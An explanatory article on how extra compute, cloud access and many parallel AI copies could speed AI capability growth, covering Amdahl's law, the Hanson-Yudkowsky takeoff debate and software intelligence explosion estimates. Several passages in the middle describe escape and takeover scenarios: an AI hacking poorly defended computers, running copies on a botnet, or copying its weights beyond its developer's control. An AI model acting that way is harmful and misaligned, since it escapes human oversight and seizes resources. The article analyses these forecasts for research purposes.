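# Parallel computing and cloud resources as a route to rapid growth in AI capability

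## What it means to make an AI more capable by giving it more computers

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software, so its owner can copy it, run it on more machines, and set the copies to work on different parts of a problem at the same time. Nobody can do this with human experts. Sotala (2012) pointed out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a child needs two to three decades before doing most kinds of productive work, while a copy of a digital mind needs only access to the hardware that runs it. How much capability the extra machines add, and how fast, matters for forecasts of AI progress and for laws on computing power.

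### Training a model and running it

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, a program feeds the network an enormous number of examples in batches and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the network's mistakes. The developer can then run the model with its weights fixed, which is called inference. The network takes in text and produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

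Both activities take computing power, or compute. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which carry out many calculations at once. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. This measure of the amount of work is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed; *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens the two to a stock and a flow. A chip that performs a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second performs 86,400 quadrillion in a day.

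The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). One chip performing 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 1.16 million days to do that much work. Ten thousand chips would need almost four months and 100,000 would need 12 days if they never waited for data, but in practice they do. The report says that the first and most computationally intensive stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

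Running a trained model takes little compute compared with training it. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) uses a formula of two FLOP per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses 200 billion FLOP per token, and the compute for one 10^26 FLOP training run would be enough to process 500 trillion tokens. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed to run them further.

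An instance is one running copy of a model. Running a model does not change its weights, so many instances can use the same weights at once, each on its own task. An agent is an instance that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. An agent team is a group of agents that work on one task and share their results.

The chips sit in data centres, large buildings full of computers with their own power supply and cooling. Most users rent time on them over the internet, which is called cloud computing. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the official US definition, describes it as on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that a customer can take up and give back quickly, with very little effort on either side.

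### Three uses of extra compute

Someone with more compute can let one instance of an AI think longer, run more instances, or train a better model. These produce benefits on very different timescales.

Recent models give better answers when they think longer because developers have trained them to write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model given more compute writes more steps. Bengio and colleagues call this inference-time scaling (also called test-time compute) and report particularly large gains from it in mathematics, software engineering and science. The gains are immediate because nobody has to build or train anything new, but the user waits longer for an answer because the model produces its steps one after another.

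The delay in adding instances is the time it takes to start a copy of the model on an idle machine. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) measured this for several popular models and found that it took about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds at around 70 billion, and 300 seconds above 400 billion. Much of this delay is avoidable, because the software starts its processes and loads blocks of weights one by one. A reorganised version was up to 7.2 times faster to start. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked only on copying the weights. In a rack of tightly connected Nvidia chips, they copied a model with 1.6 trillion parameters from one machine to several others in about 0.32 seconds, compared with 87 seconds for the existing tool. The other start-up steps still take time, but anyone with idle chips can have more instances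 within minutes.

Running more copies of an AI requires more chips. Each copy in Zhu and colleagues' experiment needed four. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts republished as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, that copies multiply quickly until they fill the available hardware. A new instance is exactly as able as the old one, so any gain has to come from what the group does with the extra copies.

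Training a better model makes every instance more capable, but it takes months. The final training run is only the last step. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the work that comes before it: experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, testing competing ideas, and training whole models that companies never release.

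Developers could use more chips to shorten the final run, but they have used them to make runs bigger, and runs have also grown longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that training times at the frontier have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects the rise to stop at roughly nine months, around 2027, because training methods improve about threefold a year and chips deliver about 35% more computation per dollar each year. A developer planning a very long run would therefore do better to wait and start a shorter one with better methods and chips.

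### Serial and parallel work

More machines help only when the work is parallel, meaning that different machines can do its steps at the same time. Serial work, in which steps must wait for the result of an earlier step, benefits from faster machines but not from more of them.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference between parallel and serial work. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many of the blanks independently, so ten solvers could take one each. In a hard puzzle, every blank depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of reasoning. A stack of easy puzzles may need as many FLOP in total as a single hard one, but extra processors speed up only the stack, a difference that a FLOP count doesn't show.

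The distinction also explains why letting a model think longer and running more copies of it are not interchangeable. The transformer, the design behind most current models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Liu and colleagues argue that a single pass cannot solve long serial problems in general, however much parallel computation each layer does. When the model writes out its reasoning, each step can build on the last, which allows a longer chain of serial computation. But their argument concerns solving a problem in the general case, and many of the cases that come up in practice may have a parallel shortcut or need only an approximate answer.

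### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Most real jobs combine work that can be divided among processors with work that must be done in sequence. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that the sequential part limits the gain from adding processors, in a paper that defended single fast processors over many slower ones connected together. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for data housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential. He thought engineers might halve this work in a machine dedicated to one purpose, but that they were highly unlikely to cut it to a third. Even with such reductions, housekeeping alone would limit the machine to five to seven times the speed of sequential processing.

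Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Later writers turned the argument into the formula that now carries his name, and Sotala applies it to digital minds in this form:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the share of the job that can run in parallel and n is the number of machines. If the job takes one unit of time on one machine, then on n machines the serial part still takes 1 − f and the parallel part takes f/n. The speedup is the time on one machine divided by the time on n machines.

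If 95 hours of a 100-hour job can run in parallel, 1,000 machines cut those 95 hours to less than six minutes. The other five hours must still run serially, so the whole job runs about 20 times faster. Even a million machines would barely improve on that, because the serial hours limit the speedup to 20 times. Making 99% of the job parallel would raise the limit to 100 times. Past a certain point, reorganising the work speeds it up far more than adding machines does.

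Two decades later, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results that seemed to break this limit. His group at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran three engineering problems on a machine with 1,024 processors: stress in a beam, surface waves, and unstable fluid flow. The speedups were between 1,016 and 1,021. The serial share was 0.4 to 0.8%, and putting those shares directly into Amdahl's formula gives a maximum speedup of only about 110 to 200.

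Gustafson's explanation was that hardly anyone outside academic research runs the same problem on a bigger machine. An engineer who gets more processors chooses a finer grid or more time steps, and expects the answer in about the same time as before. The parallel part of the job grows with the machine. The serial part, such as loading the program, hardly grows at all. So he held the running time constant in place of the job:

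scaled speedup = (1 − f) + f × n

With f at 95% and 1,000 machines, this comes to about 950. The two formulas drift apart quickly as machines are added:

| Machines | Amdahl: fixed job, 95% parallel | Gustafson: growing job, 95% parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 950,000 |

The Sandia team did not disprove Amdahl's law, although within days of an award for the work, major newspapers suggested that it had (*Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, 1988). Shi (1996) showed in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two formulas are the same equation with "share" defined differently. Amdahl's f is a share of the time the job would take on a single machine, while Gustafson's is a share of the time it takes on the parallel one.

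Suppose the 1,000 machines above run for 100 hours, with five hours of serial work and 95 hours in which all of them are busy. A single machine would need 95,005 hours for the same job. The five serial hours are about 0.005% of that total, and with that share Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 950.

The gain from adding computers depends on whether the job is fixed or can grow. Suppose an AI laboratory wants to test a new training method, and the test consists of 30 days of steps that must run one after another. With 1,000 times the hardware, the laboratory could test 1,000 methods at once and have all the results after 30 days, but it could not get a single result in 43 minutes. This is close to a thousandfold gain if progress needs many independent results, but much less if each test depends on the result of the last one.

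Gustafson's formula measures how much work the machines do. More work can make a simulation better by allowing a finer grid, but more research does not always produce more knowledge. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that two teams doing the same work produce little more than one, since a second copy of a paper is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers, human or artificial, speed up progress only to the extent that they can find different useful things to do at the same time and then combine their results. Much of the disagreement about AI progress is over whether research is more like Amdahl's fixed job or Gustafson's growing one.

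### Takeoff and the three positions

The disagreement is mostly about how much extra computers, and extra copies of an AI running on them, could shorten takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less.

On one view, a single AI system could buy or hack its way onto far more machines and become a dominant power before people have time to react. This would be easier if there were a hardware overhang, meaning that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems existed before the software for them did.

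Others expect research to accelerate AI progress. Large numbers of AI instances would improve AI software, the better software would get more out of the same chips, and these gains would help produce further gains. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software could advance by 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at recent rates before reaching its limits.

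The third position is that growth will be slower. In Trammell's version, automated research will speed up innovation a great deal, but only as fast as developers find better ways to divide the work among many machines and combine the results.

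## The case for a sudden jump: one AI spreads onto many machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known argument that more computers could make an AI far more capable almost overnight. He made it in his December 2008 essay "Hard Takeoff", during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The debate fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for explosive self-improvement by an AI.

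Yudkowsky had several reasons for expecting a jump. For example, an AI might rewrite its own program, or a few last changes to its design might turn a mediocre mind into a brilliant one. The reason relevant here is what he called a resource bonanza, in which an AI suddenly gains far more computing power.

### From a thousand processors to the internet

Yudkowsky imagines an AI of middling sophistication running on a cluster of a thousand processors. It can improve its own program, but the changes it already has in mind would take it another fifty years, so it has effectively stalled. It then studies the code of operating systems and routers and takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky thought this might require only fairly simple reasoning, applied to millions of bytes of machine code, which people find very hard to read. A law-abiding AI could reach the same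 position by selling a service in almost unlimited demand. It would rent huge amounts of computing power, run the service on half of it to pay the bills, and use the other half to improve itself.

At this point the AI has more hardware but the same program, so the gain depends on how well the program uses computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible moves by brute force. Such a program needs exponentially more computing power for each equal step up in ranking. People seem to improve roughly in line with the hours they study, which Yudkowsky attributed to learning the game's regularities. He guessed that an AI somewhere between Deep Blue and a human player in this respect might need 10,000 times the computing power to improve itself 10 times as fast.

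On that guess, fifty years would become five. Yudkowsky relied on feedback for the rest. An AI with 10,000 times the hardware runs each improvement to its code on all of that hardware, so each improvement does more to produce the next one. He compared this to a pile of uranium, in which neutrons split atoms and the split atoms release more neutrons. In a small, "subcritical" pile, too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out. In a larger pile, each neutron passes more atoms on its way out. At some size the pile becomes "supercritical" and the reaction grows, even though the uranium itself is the same.

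The arithmetic depends on k, here the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, and the series adds up to 10. At 0.99 it adds up to 100. Above 1 the series has no limit, because every round is larger than the last. At 1.01, the thousandth round is about 20,000 times the size of the first.

So a modest push could make a big difference to an AI already close to the threshold. But how fast it then grows also depends on how long each round takes. In a uranium pile, a round can take a tiny fraction of a second. If an AI needed a month per round, with k at 1.01 it would take almost six years to double its rate of improvement. The comparison explains how a jump could happen, but it isn't evidence that a real AI would be near the threshold or would get through its rounds quickly.

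Yudkowsky used evolution as evidence that extra computing power keeps bringing gains. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and its prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. He argued that our brains would be far bigger if each step towards human intelligence had needed exponentially more brain. He added that such comparisons are always risky, since evolution may mostly have rearranged the primate brain rather than made it more powerful. Hanson replied that a fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns.

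Yudkowsky also thought that steady progress was unlikely once an AI was improving itself. Either its improvements would fail to produce further ones and progress would stop, or each would lead to more and progress would explode. Anything in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He expected the explosion to take weeks, but thought his argument would hold even if it took two years. He also thought people would see little warning in the economy. In a later exchange, he wrote that he expects economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies, with no period of 3,000% growth first.

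### One big mind or many small ones

Yudkowsky wanted the extra hardware to make one larger mind. He thought separate copies talking to each other would gain much less from it, because words carry little information compared with the connections inside a single mind. In his view, a thousand scientists who have between them read every paper in a field are not equal to one scientist who has read them all and can connect their contents directly, and four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. He wrote that only a foolish manager would replace a programmer who has ten years of experience with ten programmers who have one year each.

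Yudkowsky also expected a hundred researchers working for a hundred years to achieve more than ten thousand working for one year, even though the total hours are the same, because each generation of ideas can build on the last. This advantage of serial over parallel work is why he cared so much about the speed of thought. He complained that Hanson's economic models treated AIs as "little black boxes" that resemble people but cost less, and left out what would happen if someone made the boxes faster or bigger.

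The argument about time is stronger than the one about chimpanzees. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in design as well as size, and Yudkowsky thought the improvements in design almost certainly mattered more. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if someone only made one design larger. He also pointed out that people who believe groups are superior had never compared a hundred humans with a single mind that had a brain fifty times as large, but nobody else had made that comparison either.

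Today's neural networks are another problem for the big-mind view. A trained model has a fixed number of parameters, and running it on more chips doesn't add any. If such a model took over a million machines, it could immediately run more copies of itself or let some of them think for longer, but it couldn't get any bigger until someone, possibly the model itself, trained a new network. So a resource bonanza would at first produce mostly the crowd of separate minds that Yudkowsky rated so low.

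### How many copies a botnet could hold

Sotala was more optimistic about large groups of copies. Members of a human group have their own interests, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Copies of one digital mind could share a single goal and avoid such conflicts. A mind trying to improve itself could also use copies as test subjects. It could make thousands, change each one differently, watch them over a long period, and delete those that had got worse.

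Sotala also saw advantages in a single faster or larger mind. A mind that runs 10% faster than an equally able rival gains more than a month of thinking every year. More parallel hardware might not make a mind faster, but he thought it could act like a larger working memory, letting the mind follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations in each decision. He cited findings that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species.

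Sotala then estimated how far a digital mind could spread by hacking. A botnet is a network of computers that an intruder controls without their owners' knowledge. Studies disagreed about how large botnets get: some rarely found more than a few thousand machines, while the highest estimate was 350,000. For the power of each machine, he used Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to science. In 2012 it had 290,000 active computers and performed about 10^15 FLOP per second. Sotala gives only his inputs and his result, but the steps between them are simple:

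- 10^15 divided by 290,000 is about 3.4 billion FLOP per second for each computer.
- He assumed that future home computers would be 100 times as powerful, which makes about 340 billion.
- A botnet of 350,000 such computers would perform about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP per second.
- If one mind needs 10^13 FLOP per second, the botnet could run about 12,000 copies.

Sotala called this estimate relatively conservative, because he assumed that a digital mind would be no better at hacking than the most successful human criminals. But the result changes enormously with the inputs. Most of the alternatives below use figures that he himself quotes.

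| Input changed | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 12,000 |
| Home computers no faster than in 2012 | 120 |
| 3,000 computers in the botnet | 100 |
| 10^14 FLOP per second for each mind | 1,200 |
| 10^11 FLOP per second for each mind | 1.2 million |
| 10^18 FLOP per second for each mind | about an eighth of one copy |

The last row uses the low end of an estimate of the computing needed to simulate a human brain in detail. Uncertainty about how much computing a mind needs matters far more than uncertainty about hacking.

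The calculation also counts only arithmetic speed. A copy that needs 10^13 FLOP per second would occupy about 29 home computers, which would have to work as one machine over ordinary internet connections. Sotala doesn't consider whether those computers have enough memory to hold the mind or could exchange data fast enough.

Sotala treated a takeover in hours or weeks as a cautious assumption for planning, because it leaves people the least time to prepare. He did not claim it was the most likely outcome, and he thought it might have attracted too much attention. A digital mind that developed over decades could also be dangerous, and one that had been weak for years could still become powerful suddenly after a breakthrough in hardware or software.

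### Hardware overhang

A sudden jump is only possible if there is spare hardware. Sotala warned that if software progressed more slowly than hardware, there would be a hardware overhang, which would grow the longer the software took. According to Epoch AI, computation per dollar improves by about 35% a year, so a ten-year delay would let the same money run about 20 times as many copies.

Yudkowsky also described an overhang in speed. Processors in 2008 ran at two billion cycles per second, while neurons fire at most around a hundred times per second. He suspected that the brain does so much in parallel mostly to make up for its slow parts, and that a well-designed program on a medium-sized cluster could think much faster than a person while using less total computing power than the brain. AI capability would then jump once people learned how to write such a program, even without extra machines.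 However, processor speed alone does not determine how fast a program thinks, since a large current model needs many billions of operations for each token of its reasoning.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made hardware overhang part of a general account of takeoff. He expressed the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom described the rate of improvement in an AI system as optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve. He argued that recalcitrance is low for adding hardware, since a project with more money can buy or rent more machines. He expected optimisation power to rise once the AI itself was doing much of the work. He therefore thought a takeoff lasting days, months or a few years was more likely than one lasting decades.

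Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of anything today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Faster chips help with speed and more chips help build a collective, but neither directly produces quality, which depends on the mind's design and training. However, Bostrom thought that any of these forms could eventually develop the others.

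Bostrom and Sotala wrote before large language models existed. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), by a blogger called devrandom, applies the argument to these models. The chips used to train a model can afterwards run many copies of it, more than a million for one version of Meta's Llama 3. If this also holds for the first model with human-level abilities, its developer will have about a million human-level workers as soon as training ends, without hacking or buying more computers.

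devrandom expected these copies to form a collective superintelligence. Since their weights are identical, they can all understand text that one of them has written. They can also learn together: when the developer fine-tunes one copy, which means giving it a small amount of extra training, the result can go to all the others. Human colleagues have no comparable way of passing on a skill.

Readers of the post were less sure. Identical copies share blind spots, and several readers suggested that human groups gain a lot from the differences between their members. Another reader pointed out that the world already has eight billion human minds, so a million more would matter to the economy but might not transform it. Someone else doubted that intelligence adds up at all, since a hundred thousand instances of GPT-4 working together did not seem as clever as a GPT-7 would be. The size of the overhang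 is therefore much easier to establish than its effect.

### Hanson's reply: growth is not local

Hanson agreed that growth could become very fast. In the 2008 debate, he thought historical trends pointed to a transition sometime in the next century, lasting several years, after which the world economy would grow a hundred or a thousand times faster than now. But he found it implausible that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could outgrow everybody else. He called this question locality and thought it was the real point of disagreement.

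Hanson's argument rests on a distinction between a system's architecture, or basic design, and its content, the many smaller parts and pieces of knowledge it uses. He expected AIs to improve mostly by accumulating content. Developers would adopt common standards, as they do with most technologies, and share their improvements or sell them to each other. The AI industry as a whole might then grow very quickly, but no single project would get far ahead.

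A project could get far ahead of the others only if it found many powerful improvements in architecture that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled its power would multiply that power by about a million. Hanson thought this was far too little, because he estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude to go from insignificance to taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect so much growth within a week. He imagined some years of ordinary development up to a critical point, then a further increase of a hundredfold to a millionfold, after which the AI could build molecular machines and use them to grow further.

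Hanson also gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer whose team built computer tools in the 1960s to help it build better ones. In 1968 he demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. Few teams have had such a lead in a technology that could improve itself, but Engelbart's lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

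Hanson later based the argument on economic history. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he wrote that the growth of human capacities has made only three sudden and lasting jumps, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He attributed all three mainly to better ways of sharing innovations, and noted that the gains were more widely spread each time. Many other new factors had appeared in the same period without causing a jump, so he saw no reason to expect one just because AIs would be able to redesign themselves. He acknowledged that three cases are weak evidence.

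Yudkowsky answered that AIs would find it hard to share what they learned. Programs with different designs represent the same thing differently, so an AI can modify its own code far more easily than it can sell the modification to an AI of another kind. The benefits of each improvement would therefore stay with the AI that made it. He also pointed out that many projects can use a good design at once, whereas an AI that had taken over the internet's poorly defended computers could keep its rivals off them.

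Yudkowsky thought people would be no safer even if the AIs did share everything. Biological brains cannot install the improvements that AIs trade with each other, so humanity would be like a country that no one can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology.

Developments since 2008 support parts of both positions. Most leading models are transformers and owe much of their ability to huge amounts of content, such as the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But he also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and developers have got much further with this approach than he thought possible. Yudkowsky was right that learned knowledge is hard to transfer directly, since a developer can't just add one model's weights to a model with a different design. Copies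 of the same model can share an update at once, so some of the gains stay with the company that owns it.

### Software, access and spare hardware

Yudkowsky's jump can happen only if the AI's software turns extra hardware into rapid self-improvement, the AI can reach that hardware, and there is far more of it than the AI already uses. Large-scale training has affected each condition differently.

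Yudkowsky imagined an AI that rewrites its own source code, with each change taking effect as soon as the AI runs the new version. In current models, most of the ability is in the weights. Getting much better weights means training a new model, which takes months for the largest, and the uranium comparison is much weaker if each round takes that long. Some improvements are quicker. One reader of devrandom's post expected a million human-level copies to find ways to run more efficiently and cooperate better within a week. Nobody knows whether such improvements would be enough to keep the process going without better weights.

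Renting large amounts of computing power was new in 2008 and is now routine. But large models run best on specialised chips with a lot of memory, and most of these chips are in data centres owned by a few companies. The home computers in Sotala's botnet may be of little use to such a model. To run outside its developer's control, an AI would also have to copy its weights to the new machines, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's story could apparently move freely between machines.

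The amount of spare hardware has changed most. Yudkowsky's AI started with a thousand processors, and 10,000 times as many would be ten million, far fewer than the number of computers on the internet in 2008. A large training run today may use 100,000 of the best chips, and 10,000 times as many would be a billion, more than manufacturers have ever made. A developer could still suddenly give one model more hardware by taking chips from experiments and customers, but this would multiply the model's hardware by much less than 10,000.

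Yudkowsky had allowed for this possibility the day after "Hard Takeoff", when he described an AI that already used so much of the available hardware that it could not take off merely by getting a hundred times as much. If it was also bad at improving itself, human researchers might push it fairly smoothly up to the level of an average person. He thought this less likely than a jump and said it would count against his views to some degree. The hardware part of his scenario fits how companies have developed their leading models well.

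The overhang that devrandom described grows as training clusters grow, and it doesn't depend on unused hardware. But a developer that finishes a new model has usually been running the previous one on similar chips, so each copy becomes more capable but the number of copies it can run need not change much. A sudden jump would require the new model to be much better than the old one at something important, such as doing AI research without human help. devrandom also mentioned that groups of weaker models might reach human-level performance before any single model does. Each group would need more hardware than a single human-level model, which would leave less spare hardware when a group first succeeded.

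## The case for an acceleration: large numbers of AI researchers working at once

If the copies that devrandom described could do AI research without human help, their developer could have them all work on improving AI software without adding chips. Software here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, data, network designs, and the tools and instructions around a model. If each round of improvement came faster than the last, this would be a software intelligence explosion.

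### A hundred million researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought this argument to a wide audience with *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He used prices to estimate how many AI researchers the world's AI chips could house by 2027:

- He expected tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, each costing about $1 an hour.
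- A dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from a leading model, so the chips could produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
- He guessed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour.
- A trillion tokens an hour is then the output of very roughly 200 million people. Keeping half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million.

A leading AI company had a few hundred researchers at the time. Aschenbrenner guessed that a millionfold increase in research effort would make progress at least ten times as fast, which would fit a decade of software progress into a year. He expected the speedup to be smaller than the increase in effort, mainly because the new researchers would have to share a limited supply of compute for experiments.

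He also pointed out that a developer could trade copies for speed. He cites one estimate that k^3 copies of a model can be exchanged for one copy that runs k^2 times as fast. If k is 5, 125 copies become one that runs 25 times as fast. The chips then do a fifth as much work in total, but they finish serial work much sooner.

The guess about human thinking speed matters a lot here, because an AI may need many more tokens than a person to reach the same result. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider the possibility that the first AI able to do every part of AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, at least until the software became more efficient.

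### How progress could feed on itself

A huge research staff would speed up progress at first, but progress might then slow as the easy improvements ran out. Eth and Davidson illustrate both outcomes with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Once it has written two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. Whether progress then keeps speeding up or slows down depends on how many papers the later doublings take.

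| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if progress fizzles | Months | Papers needed if it explodes | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both the fizzling and the explosive case. Progress fizzles if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce only doubles each time. In the explosive case, the total time approaches eight months as the doublings continue, so the software would become infinitely good after eight months. That is impossible, so something has to slow the process down before then.

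Economists describe the same contest with a more general equation. Leaving out constants, it is:

growth rate of S = R^a × S^(−b)

S is the quality of the software and R is the research effort. The exponent a reflects the penalty for working in parallel. If a were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress, but at 0.6 the rate rises only about 1.5 times because researchers duplicate and obstruct each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

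When people do the research, R depends on how many of them a company hires. When AIs do it on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to S, since software that is twice as good supports twice as much research. Putting S in place of R gives:

growth rate of S = S^a × S^(−b) = S^(a − b)

Progress therefore accelerates if a is larger than b, or in other words if r = a/b is above 1.

Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, so r is 1.2. After a tenfold improvement in software, the larger research effort multiplies the pace by 10^0.6, or about 4, and the harder ideas divide it by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Growth is then 1.26 times as fast as before. If b is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8, the harder ideas divide the pace by 5.6, and growth is 0.71 times as fast. These changes compound. After six tenfold improvements, growth is about four times as fast as at the start if r is 1.2, and about an eighth as fast if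 r is 0.8.

This r plays much the same role as k in Yudkowsky's uranium comparison, but there is some hope of measuring it. When software improves at a steady rate, R^a has to grow as fast as S^b, so S grows a/b times as fast as R. This means r can be found without knowing a or b, by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort.

### Estimates of r

Epoch AI made this calculation for several kinds of software, using the number of researchers in each field to measure effort. It had the best data for computer vision, where it estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AIs need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider the computer vision result the most relevant to advanced AI.

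Those figures come from a period when human researchers gained computing power every year. In the later Forethought paper on how quick and big an explosion would be, Davidson and Tom Houlden adjusted the computer vision figure step by step to fit AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips.

| Adjustment by Davidson and Houlden | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
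| Models also improve after their main training, for example through better tools and instructions | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines that make new kinds of algorithm possible | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The result is close to 1, and several of the steps are guesses. Without the doubling in the second row, the result would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a chance of about 60% that progress would at first accelerate.

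Estimates of r based on historical data can also wrongly include efficiency gains that came from larger training runs rather than from research. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A company that only trained bigger transformers would therefore record a growing efficiency gain without inventing anything. If its stock of chips were fixed, much of this gain would disappear.

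These experiments were small, and applying their results to leading models means extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000. The newsletter's author also thinks that much recent progress has come from better data, which may depend less on scale, and that software is now improving about tenfold a year. Most estimates of r assume threefold, so using his figure would raise them. On balance, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before, but still possible.

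In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and credited reasoning models for it. This is weak evidence about r, because one important change in method can speed up progress for a while whether or not the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence.

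### How much faster, and for how long

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down once AIs have taken over the research, but not how fast it is at first. Davidson and Houlden start from an AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which multiplies research labour by 900. They estimate that software progress would become 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32.

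The estimate is based partly on the answers of five AI researchers who were asked how much such an AI would speed up AI progress as a whole. Their answers averaged about fivefold. If half of all progress comes from software, software progress would have to be ten times as fast to produce that increase. When the same researchers estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the total was higher and implied a 28-fold speed-up.

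The full version of the paper's own equation gives a 15-fold increase in the pace of research. In it, research effort depends equally on thinking and on compute for experiments. Because the compute is fixed, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace only by the square root of 30, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many copies helps even less, because the parallel penalty of 0.6 also applies. This halves to an exponent of 0.3, so the extra copies multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Multiplying 5.5 by 2.8 gives 15.

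So in this equation, greater speed increases the pace of progress much more than extra copies do. The 900-fold increase would make progress 30 times as fast if it came entirely from speed, but less than 8 times as fast if it came entirely from copies at human speed. The trade that Aschenbrenner described would also bring a small gain, because 125 copies multiply the pace by 4.3, while one copy that thinks 25 times as fast multiplies it by 5.

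Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements already.

They then asked how far software could improve before it reached its limits. They assumed that the first AI able to automate AI research would take 10^28 FLOP to train. A human brain may use the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP over 30 years of learning, so they estimated that software could improve by two to six orders of magnitude just by matching the efficiency of human learning.

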